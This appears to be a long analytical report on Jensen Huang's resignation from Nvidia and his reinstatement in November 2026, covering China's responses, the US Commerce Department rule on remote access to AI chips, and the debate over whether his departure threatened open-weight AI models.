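Neoclouds, the customers that rent out GPUs, had more cause to worry. They often carry a lot of debt, and several rely on Nvidia's financial backing to borrow for their data centres. Critics call this circular, because Nvidia's support helps pay for purchases of its own chips. Kress was known to have resisted some of these deals, and investors feared that she would now cut them back. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's neocloud investments had already fallen under Huang, from $36 billion to $32 billion over the quarter.

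Nvidia said on 17 November that its commitments to a neocloud take effect only when the neocloud has secured financing and its data-centre capacity is running. Nvidia can reduce or cancel the commitments if that takes too long. Asked whether this was a change, Kress said, "Is it new? No." She also said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees, which may have mattered more to a neocloud planning its next loan.

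Nvidia's business visibly shrank in China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the third quarter, about 2% of its revenue and forty times what it had earned from licensed H20 sales in all of fiscal 2026. Kress now said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and that its forecasts included none, according to Hanson in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. It is hard to tell how much the scandal contributed, because Beijing was already restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

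The mood among staff is harder to judge from outside. Some employees were calling for Huang's return, and Hinchliffe mentions reports of loyalists leaving after he did. When an analyst asked about keeping talent, Kress acknowledged "diverse opinions" and said that employees remained committed to "their life's work" at Nvidia. She gave no figures for departures, and ten days is too short for many people to find another job and resign.

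Kress also had to cover for Huang in politics, where he was hardest to replace because he had been able to ring the president. When an analyst asked how Nvidia would fare under a Democratic Congress that might want to slow AI down, she gave a sensible answer about the public's hostility to data centres and the need to reassure communities about jobs.

Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could carry out its plans without its founder, but had yet to show who would set its direction. The first conclusion may be too generous. Chip companies commit to designs and factory capacity years ahead, so Nvidia's first ten days without Huang would have looked much the same whether or not he was indispensable.

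### Huang's offer and the board's answer

On the morning of Tuesday 17 November, Huang posted his first public statement since resigning. *‘I own my mistakes’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an apology to the board and an offer to come back. Huang wrote that he had "made serious mistakes in my personal life" and had "created problems for the Board that I deeply regret". He said he would be "honored to answer these calls and return as CEO" if the directors decided that his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company "and America".

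There had been "calls" for Huang's reinstatement. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for it, and on Monday Trump had told reporters that he "would not mind" it. But Reuters had also reported by Monday that the directors were not considering the idea. Huang may also have approached them privately, but his public offer, made hours before the company's results, let shareholders and staff know he was available and meant the board would have to answer.

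Jones answered that afternoon at the start of the earnings call, before Kress gave any figures. He said that Huang had resigned voluntarily, that the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation", and that it "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He declined to take questions about the circumstances or "the ongoing investigation", a phrase that confirmed Joon Kim's inquiry was continuing after the resignation. Eight analysts then asked questions for about 20 minutes, and none mentioned Huang by name.

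Jones also gave the reason for Huang's departure, which Nvidia had left out of its announcement on 12 November. He said Huang had left after the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", its standards and its "cultural norms". This was the closest the board had come to saying that Huang broke its rules, but it was not a finding, because Kim had not yet reported. Jones did not say which behaviour he meant or whether Huang or the press had disclosed it. "Voluntarily" is also difficult to square with Bloomberg's account that Huang had no choice.

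Many people took the refusal as final, though Jones had described only what the directors intended that day and had set no condition that Huang could fail to meet. Dan Ives, an analyst and prominent admirer of the company, had already told Newsweek on 15 November that he saw "no chance" of Huang returning as chief executive. The directors reinstated Huang six days after the refusal, before Heidrick & Struggles had found anyone else.

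## How Beijing and Chinese AI companies responded

Chinese officials commented extensively in November on the spying allegation and new American limits on chips, but they seem to have said nothing in public about whether Huang should have resigned or should return. Chinese AI companies worried mainly about the limits. Some were already looking for more Nvidia computing power abroad before he resigned, and his return on 23 November did little to help them.

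### The denials

On 9 November, the day after Huang admitted infidelity, Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about reports that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026) records him replying that the ministry had responded to this the week before. He called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated" and a smear. In Chinese, he expressed "purely unsubstantiated" with an idiom about chasing the wind and clutching at shadows.

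AFP followed up the next day by asking directly whether she worked for Chinese intelligence and whether President Xi Jinping would discuss it with Trump. Guo said only that the ministry had explained its position many times and that the two governments were in touch about their leaders' meetings, according to the Chinese news portal ifeng.

Guo rejected the story in general but did not say that this particular woman had no ties to the Ministry of State Security. Beijing's denial is therefore less specific than it sounds, though it is often quoted as if it settled the point. The omission is only weak evidence that she had any ties, since foreign ministries rarely discuss who works for their spy agencies, and a spokesman may well not know.

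On 12 November the BBC asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, how China would react if the scandal led Washington to restrict technology exports further. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, Mao said the United States should stop fabricating spy narratives as a pretext for "technology restrictions". Mao used a harsher term in Chinese, which the business news service Yicai quotes as *keji fengsuo*, or "technology blockade". *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) translates it the same way. The ministry may have softened the English because Trump was due in Shenzhen the following week for the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum.

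Yicai published Mao's remark at 3.27 p.m. Beijing time, more than six hours before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. Some coverage nevertheless presents the remark as a reaction to the resignation.

At the first briefing after the announcement, on 13 November, Bloomberg's reporter mentioned a CNN report in which several sources said the intelligence did not prove Alice Huang was a spy. Mao replied only that China had made its position clear, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's record. Mao could have agreed with CNN's sources, but that would have meant discussing the evidence, including Alice Huang's reported contacts with Chinese intelligence.

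### What state media printed

Xinhua, the state news agency, gave Guo's denial on 9 November one sentence in its Chinese report. The sentence mentions foreign media hype about a "Chinese spy" in "the Nvidia affair" but names neither Jensen Huang nor Alice Huang, so readers who had missed the story would have struggled to work out what Guo was denying.

Xinhua's *Jensen Huang resigns as president, CEO, board member of NVIDIA* (2026) is just as short. It reports only that the board announced his resignation from all three posts on Thursday, effective immediately. It doesn't mention the affairs, the spying claims or Mao's complaint about pretexts. Nvidia's announcement had given no reason either, so Xinhua may simply have repeated it. But a state agency can't easily explain why Huang was in trouble without repeating an accusation against China's main intelligence service, and Xinhua had little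 to gain by trying when Trump was about to arrive.

Censors did not completely suppress the allegation. The ifeng article put Alice Huang's Chinese name and AFP's question in its headline, and Caixin published its long investigation of Megaspeed.

The Global Times, a combative state-run newspaper, went further than Xinhua. Ng reports that it criticised political interference in American technology companies and argued that Huang's departure showed how national security concerns increasingly constrain commercial decisions about China. This was about as close as state media came to regretting that he had left. Its argument fits the events only loosely, since the spying reports alone had not turned the directors against him.

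Wu Xinbo, an American studies scholar at Fudan University who advises the Foreign Ministry, told Ng that China would develop its own chips whatever Washington did. Wu described two camps in China, one that wants to keep buying American chips because they perform better and one that wants to concentrate on domestic chips. He thought tighter US controls would strengthen the second camp. Huang had used much the same argument for years to urge Washington not to tighten controls.

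### The American measures

Four days after the resignation, the US Commerce Department closed most of the rental route that Chinese companies had been using. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards. The rule came into force on 19 November, with a 90-day grace period for data centres already serving Chinese customers. Early reports wrongly said that the rule itself would start 90 days later.

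The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the text. The bureau's existing powers mainly cover goods, software and technology, so the rule does not regulate the act of logging in to a foreign computer. Instead it regulates the chips at the other end:

1. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.
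2. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts providing that much computing to such companies.
3. An operator that was doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The bureau will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. That should help ByteDance, TikTok's owner, with its video feeds but not with training its chatbots.

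Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the rule's threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that the January rule on the H200 also used. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The 2,248 servers that Megaspeed seems to have bought for Alibaba's subsidiary Apex would have been more than twenty times the threshold.

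Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, but this would be of limited use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's ultimate parent is American. Megaspeed had its headquarters, data centres or planned sites in the first four of these countries. The legality of its server shipments to Malaysia and its rental to Apex was open to argument under the old rules, but both would now need a licence.

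Foreign chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule also leaves them fewer ways to do so. Chinese companies that design their own chips may therefore find it harder to have them made abroad.

Other measures were under way in the same weeks:

| Measure | What it restricts | Remote access covered? | Latest known status |
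|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule: data centres | Chips used to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Commerce rule: five countries | Advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Indirectly | In force since 19 November |
| Commerce rule: chip factories | Ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled one | No | In force since 19 November |
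| Blacklisting of Megaspeed and Apex | Unlicensed supply of US technology to either company | Indirectly | Announced 23 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access itself | Yes | Passed the House in January, 369 to 22; awaiting the Senate on 12 November |
| Ban on new Chinese optical transceivers | US imports of parts that link servers with light signals | No | In preparation in mid-November |

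### Whether the scandal caused the rule

The timing suggests that it did. The rule appeared 18 days after the first report about Alice Huang, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said on the day of the resignation that consensus was growing in Congress to restrict chip exports to China.

But the rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and officials are unlikely to have drafted those changes in 18 days. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from another law firm, calls it "long-awaited". The administration had said in May 2025 that it would replace the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally repeals it. Morrison Foerster thought the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing and may have made it stricter, but much of the work must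 have been done beforehand.

The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had reportedly pressed staff to approve sales to China faster, so the bureau may have wanted to make clear whose policy this was. The council answers to Marco Rubio, whose memo about Alice Huang had circulated among senior officials that spring. The affair could plausibly have influenced the rule through him, although nobody involved has said publicly that it did.

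Mao's charge that spy stories were a pretext for restrictions therefore looks weak. Washington had been restricting chip exports since 2022 without needing such a pretext, and the ministries did not pursue the charge when they responded to the rule itself.

### Beijing's answer to the rule

Both ministries responded on 17 November. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American laws that bind companies in other countries. He said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

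The Commerce Ministry's statement came out at half past eight that evening and was tougher. The *National Business Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, printed it in full. The ministry said that Washington was stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and "firmly opposed", and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, without naming any. It also asked Washington to return to negotiation.

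Chinese ministries use these phrases often, so it helps to compare them with an earlier statement. In June the same ministry commented on the American guidance of 31 May about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Its spokeswoman, He Yongqian, said China had "consistently opposed" such measures and urged Washington to correct its mistakes, according to Xinhua. She did not threaten countermeasures. The May guidance only restated an old rule, while the November rule took away something Chinese companies had been using legally. That difference is enough to explain the stronger language.

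On 17 November, Beijing responded to the restrictions with arguments about trade and sovereignty. Neither ministry mentioned Huang, Nvidia or spying, although Mao had linked the spy story to technology restrictions five days earlier.

### The rush for capacity

The evidence that Chinese companies rushed to secure Nvidia computing power comes from one Reuters report of 12 November, which cites three unnamed people. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) carries it. These people described several kinds of activity:

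- A major Chinese cloud provider, which they would not name, had discussed internally whether to lock in Nvidia capacity overseas.
- Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity.
- Smaller AI laboratories were considering something similar, including approaches to large providers in South-East Asia.
- Traders and middlemen in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips to sell on the grey market.

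"Rush" is a strong word for this. The first three items are discussions, enquiries and plans, and Reuters reported no signed contracts, prices or quantities. It named the region but no countries. Only the grey-market traders seem to have been buying chips, while the AI companies wanted to rent. Two of the three people described the stockpiling and said buyers feared a wider crackdown on smuggling.

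A grey market existed. Reuters found procurement records showing that a Chinese university with close ties to the military, and on the US export blacklist, had bought H200s in October. In March, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a South-East Asian company, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. None of the three has been convicted. Neither case shows how much traders bought in November.

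Chinese AI companies were already looking for Nvidia chip capacity before Huang resigned. The Business Times published the Reuters story as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) at 3.26 p.m. Beijing time on 12 November, more than six hours before Nvidia's announcement, and Reuters must have spoken to its sources earlier. American newspapers had already reported that the board was preparing to oust Huang, so some companies may have expected him to leave.

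The people who spoke to Reuters said companies feared that the scandal would give momentum to the Remote Access Security Act. The danger seemed to come from the attention on Megaspeed and companies like it, which would have continued whoever ran Nvidia. Commentators soon attributed the anxiety to the loss of Huang's lobbying instead. Ng, for instance, wrote that his departure threatened to weaken a leading voice in Washington for selling chips to China. But that lobbying had not stopped the House from passing the act by a huge majority in January, when Huang was still in his job and in favour with the president.

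Investors in China took a similar view the next day. Shares in the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell, while the chipmaker Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%, its best in six months (China Money Network, *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears*, 2026, summarising a Reuters report). The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics warned that tighter American controls could come by the end of the year, and the new rule came out three days later.

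State media coverage was calmer. Global Times' *Several Chinese tech firms report no disruption from Nvidia CEO's exit* (2026) quotes three listed companies that told investors on 16 November that their business was unaffected. One makes testing equipment and another makes materials for cooling and shielding electronics, so they had no particular need to rent GPUs. The third, Sharetronic, provides AI computing. It said it bought equipment through "compliant" channels that didn't depend on any individual, but was also developing options based on Chinese chips in case supplies changed. Listed companies have an incentive to reassure shareholders, and their statements don't contradict what Reuters heard about AI laboratories.

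### How much a week could buy

Companies that started looking around 12 November had about a week before the rule took effect. A customer can reserve idle chips in a day or two if a data centre has any, but Chinese companies had been competing for overseas capacity since before the scandal, so few chips were probably idle. Adding capacity takes much longer, because someone has to buy and ship the servers and find the power to run them.

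Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, expected Chinese companies to have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from*). That is an increase of roughly 5,000 a day. If capacity was growing at about that rate in mid-November, Chinese companies could have added 35,000 in a week, or 3.5% of what they were already renting, but only by securing all of the new capacity.

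Reserving capacity would not have protected them for long either. The rule does not exempt existing contracts, and its 90-day grace period covers only data centres that were providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies before it came out. A company that reserved chips on 12 November that were due to come online in December could not have used them until the operator got a licence. One that started using the chips within days would have gained about three months.

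The operators have some room to resist. The rule's penalty for continuing without a licence is future export restrictions, so an operator with mostly Chinese customers and no plans to expand might carry on with the chips it has. But few data-centre companies would willingly give up buying Nvidia's next generation. Lawyers will probably also dispute the details, since Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deals "contestable".

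The grey-market buyers took less risk than companies renting computing power abroad in at least one respect, because the US government can press a data centre in Malaysia to turn away a Chinese customer but can do little about a chip already running in Shenzhen.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Wang also told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If Nvidia stopped supplying the country and demand stayed the same, the other suppliers would together have to more than double their sales to fill the gap.

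They have little spare capacity to do this. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank. Ho said buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told Ng that China could not match Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC or the memory maker SK Hynix in the short term, however determined it was. Domestic chips therefore could not have replaced the overseas computing within the 90 days the rule allows, and probably not within a year.

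Beijing was itself holding back about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, according to Reuters. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so this shipment would equal more than half the computing power Chinese companies were expected to be renting abroad.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter would amount to perhaps 100,000 H200s, so the figure may include orders that Nvidia hadn't delivered or chips that came by other routes. Even 100,000 would be about three times the week's worth of new overseas capacity. Beijing could have eased the shortage quickly by letting the chips in, and its refusal suggests that it was willing to slow down its AI companies to help its chipmakers.

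### After Huang's return

Demand had not visibly eased by 25 November, when Kok and colleagues reviewed the damage two days after the board reinstated Huang. Supply, however, had been disrupted. Ho noted that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. This case is unusually specific, but the project was already under way when it stalled, so it does not show what companies tried to buy after the scandal broke.

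Before Huang came back, the biggest companies had told investors about problems caused by the American rule, which he had no power to change. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that a future version of the company's AI model, Hunyuan, could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced computing. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

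Huang might still have argued against it in Washington, but the scandal had made that awkward. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected Nvidia to become stricter about compliance to avoid being accused again of being too close to China. The company had also stopped shipping H200s there, and a new board committee was overseeing its compliance with export controls. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought the lesson for China was not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

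Chinese companies will now have to compete for computing power at home, and Ho expects the competition to be fierce. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in domestic data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax own much less computing power and may have to rent it from those three companies, which also sell rival models.

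## The argument that Huang's fall threatened open-weight AI

People who build and use open-weight models were among the loudest in regretting Huang's resignation, because they feared that such models had lost their main American patron. They often call these models "open source", though strictly that would mean publishing the code and training data as well as the trained parameters.

### What Nvidia does for open models

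Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models under the name Nemotron, mainly for AI agents that work on long tasks. The latest set, Nemotron for Science, came out on 16 November. By March, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, the company was the largest organisation on Hugging Face, with nearly 4,000 team members. Hugging Face is the website where most open models circulate. It has more than 3 million models and a community of over 18 million people, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

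In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for exactly $12,930,300,000. The figure appears to be a joke, since 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji. A year earlier Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC that he went to Huang over the summer because open AI needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility".

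Le Fil IA's *Le départ de Jensen Huang jette un doute* (2026) reports that Nvidia also promised $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Poolside, a start-up that makes open models for writing code. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Huang with steering another start-up, Reflection AI, towards open models. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in October.

Huang's public advocacy peaked in July, a week after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington began to discuss restricting such models, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model by training on its outputs, according to Fortune (2026). Huang responded with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more than 200 companies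 and organisations signed. "These Chinese models are excellent," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), adding that American companies should be free to use them.

### The November warnings

In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) called the resignation "a major setback" for American open models and predicted that Huang's funding would "very likely dry up". The chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that "open source is under attack" (Patel, Doug et al., 2026). Parekh called the loss of an American champion "the part I worry about most".

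The Financial Times made a similar case, and Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reprints much of it. The newspaper called Huang the sector's "most vocal and influential supporter" in the United States. A venture capitalist who had invested alongside Nvidia told it that the result might be "a much more concentrated world of model providers". Delangue called it a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open AI. Both had a financial stake, since Delangue was selling his company to Nvidia and the venture capitalist had invested in the same start-ups as Nvidia.

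Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Open-weight models bring in little money, so somebody rich has to pay for them.
2. In the United States that was Nvidia, and Nvidia paid because Huang wanted it to.
3. Without Huang, people who want to restrict open models would start winning in Washington.
4. Chinese laboratories, which make the best open models, would lose access to chips, and everyone who builds on their models would suffer.

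No single commentator defended all of this. Lambert was mostly worried about money and regulation, and Patel and colleagues about China.

### Who pays for a model that anyone can copy?

A company that publishes its weights can't stop others from selling access to the same model, which makes it hard to earn back the cost of training. Lambert thinks there may be a good business in helping companies adapt open models to their own work, but nobody knows how big it is. Anthropic and OpenAI have also bought so much computing power that companies hosting open models struggle to get chips, so there is little of the price competition that should make open models cheap. Huang's money gave open-model developers time to find a business that works.

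The argument is good for the United States but weaker for open models in general. Lambert rates Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as the best Western open-weight model in a while, but still far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese developers got ahead without Huang's funding, though they used Nvidia's chips.

Money also may not be the main obstacle. "It's not money, it's talent," said Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, in a podcast that Lambert quotes. Patel argued that most of the best researchers work at a few large companies, and that some of those companies have spent more than the Chinese laboratories and still fallen behind them. If he is right, Nvidia's billions were buying less than they appeared to, and losing them would matter less. Lambert agrees about the talent but thinks researchers follow leaders, and that Huang was one. Still, Lambert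 concedes that Nemotron had not yet succeeded, even with strong people and Huang behind it.

It is unclear whether another company could have taken over Nvidia's role. Microsoft helped lead the July letter, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared it, according to Fortune (2026), but signing a letter takes little commitment. Patience (2026) reports in *No Leather Jacket Required* that in November Microsoft was letting "trusted customers" license the weights of its MAI models and run them themselves, which is more restrictive than letting anyone download them.

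### Huang's enthusiasm and Nvidia's interest

Lambert admits that Nvidia "still has the financial interests" in open models, whoever runs it. If a few closed laboratories win, they will be rich enough to design their own chips and large enough to bargain down the price of Nvidia's. Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, gives the example of Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's chips but doesn't depend on them because it had to learn to use Amazon's and Google's. Thousands of smaller companies running open models would be much better customers for Nvidia. One senior figure at an AI company told the Financial Times that Huang was "an enemy of the frontier labs" because he wanted models to become interchangeable so that the profit stayed with the chips.

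In September Huang said that open models already drove half of Nvidia's business. He was defending the Hugging Face purchase at the time, and Nvidia's accounts don't divide revenue that way. But even if the true share is much lower, any successor would have had a reason to keep releasing open models.

The harder problem is that Nvidia has little immediate need for open models, since it can probably sell every chip it makes while chips are scarce, no matter whose models run on them. Supporting open models would help protect Nvidia if that changed, but a cautious finance chief puts off that kind of spending. Colette Kress had already resisted some of Huang's riskier deals. Parekh expected her to honour the signed ones and make new ones "slower and smaller".

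But her caution would have affected the closed laboratories too. Parekh cites reports that she had pushed back on a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, and that Nvidia was offering up to $105 billion of credit support for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. That is more than five times the Hugging Face and Poolside deals combined, although a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails to pay. Less generous support from Nvidia might have hurt everyone who borrowed on its credit, though the commentators tended to treat it as bad for open models in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, can more easily raise money elsewhere.

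Elon Musk, who wanted Huang back, wrote that many of the deals behind Nvidia's supply chain were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that at least some of the critical ones would be lost. His claim was not about open models, but an Nvidia short of supplies would have had less money to spend on them. The Financial Times listed four pending deals with start-ups: investments in Thinking Machines and the chip company Groq, a partnership with Reflection, and an agreement with Hugging Face. Nvidia had signed the Hugging Face agreement in September, so a new chief executive could have dropped the other three more easily.

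### Restrictions on open models

Lambert's biggest near-term worry was "sloppy regulation at the state level", followed by national rules. Democratic candidates who wanted to regulate AI were receiving money, and Lambert thought one more strong Chinese model could set off a crisis. The opposition also included some of Nvidia's customers. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) covers a July report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls, and Sify notes that Anthropic and Amazon were missing from Huang's letter.

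It isn't clear how much Huang could have done about this. His influence was with Trump, which would help a lot against a federal ban but not much in a Democratic state legislature, where Lambert expected the trouble to start.

The scandal also made Huang a less useful advocate for open models, whether or not he kept his job. Azhar (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom*, wrote on the day of the resignation that Huang had championed open models "including, uncomfortably now, Chinese ones". There is no public evidence that Alice Huang influenced his views on these models, and his commercial motive explains those views well enough. Opponents can still suggest that she did, perhaps more effectively now that he is back and arguing for open models again.

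The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing or downloading model weights.

### Chips for Chinese laboratories

Patel and colleagues made the most accurate forecast. On 12 November they wrote that limits on remote access to chips had become much more likely, and the rule imposing them appeared four days later. But officials must have drafted most of the rule before Huang resigned, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't show that his resignation caused it.

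Models already published will stay available, because their users have copies. The rule could delay new ones, and Tencent has warned that it could delay its own. Patel and colleagues also say that Nvidia's engineers work directly with Chinese laboratories to get more out of its GPUs, and that the laboratories then publish the resulting software, such as DeepSeek's DeepEP and DeepGEMM. Parekh explains that such improvements end up in vLLM and SGLang, free programs that Western companies use to run models. If Chinese developers lose access to Nvidia's newest chips, they will tune their software for Huawei's instead, and American start-ups will lose this free engineering.

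This seems the most concrete part of the case, since it is about specific software that people use. It also has the least to do with who is chief executive, because after November any head of Nvidia would have to think hard about sending engineers to help Chinese laboratories.

### Would restrictions be a bad thing?

Calling any of this a threat assumes that open models ought to spread, which many people dispute. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards and run the model where no provider can watch for misuse. Lambert, who wants more open models, says that a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open model is "a matter of when, not if". Someone who agrees but values openness less might be glad to see the lobby for open models weakened.

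Delangue takes the opposite view, arguing that if everyone has capable models, defenders will far outnumber attackers. Their advantage depends largely on whether they can repair systems as fast as attackers find holes, because one unrepaired hole may be enough for an attack to succeed.

A person could accept the security case against Chinese laboratories and still want many more American open models. Patel and colleagues favour some restrictions on China, but they object to this kind because Chinese companies that rent chips abroad pay American firms, can be watched, and can lose their access "almost instantly". That is a fair answer to people who want leverage over China, but it is less persuasive to those worried about the models themselves, since a laboratory that loses its rented chips keeps whatever it has already trained on them.

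Others doubted that Nvidia's dominance had been healthy. Jaipragas (2026), in *Nvidia crisis*, suggested that some pain for the company might spur competition and help the West in the long run, and Patience thought the industry "may well be better off" without Huang. The Register, a technology news site, had wanted regulators to block the Hugging Face purchase, which it compared to a carmaker buying the main distributor of fuel. Developers who rely on a neutral place to publish models could reasonably worry as much about Nvidia's help as about losing it.

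### Eleven days of evidence

On the earnings call of 17 November, Kress recommitted Nvidia to open models and said it would expand Hugging Face's platform, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). She called Nemotron the most used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and said that weekly traffic there had grown 35-fold in a year. Both claims make Nvidia's position look slightly stronger than it is, because the first excludes Chinese models and the second covers all traffic on OpenRouter, including requests to closed models.

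The interim leadership showed no sign of retreat, though a retreat would have been strange only five days after the company lost its founder, with a $12.9 billion purchase still awaiting regulatory approval. Lambert had predicted that funding would gradually disappear as new models needed to be paid for, and eleven days is far too short to test that.

Huang's reinstatement then made Lambert's forecast untestable, because the forecast was about Nvidia without him. Even if the funding continues, Lambert could still have been right about what would have happened had Huang stayed away. An early cut in funding is less likely with Huang back, but the chip rule remains in force and he has less credibility on Chinese models than he had in July.

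The promises about Hugging Face are a better test of Nvidia's commitment. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) lists four. Nvidia put three in its official filing: the site will stay open to the whole industry, people will be able to upload and download what they choose, and rival chips will remain supported. Only Huang made the fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing. None applies until the purchase closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027.

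## The reinstatement of 23 November

Five days after Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, ruled out Jensen Huang's return, the directors voted unanimously to bring him back. Nothing the company said in between suggested that they would. On 18 November, the day after he ruled out Huang's return, Jones told staff that the board had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026).

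### Trump's part in the vote

CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that on 16 November President Trump said he "would not mind" a reinstatement and thought Huang had "learned a big lesson". On Sunday 22 November he openly lobbied for it, posting on Truth Social, his social network, that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. He called it "the best thing for the company, and also, for the U.S.A.", according to Orton.

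Trump also lobbied the directors in private. Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that he joined a call with the board hours before the vote and argued for Huang. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the same report but describes Trump as "chastising" the directors. Both articles rely on Semafor's unnamed sources, so they count as one account, and the milder wording is safer.

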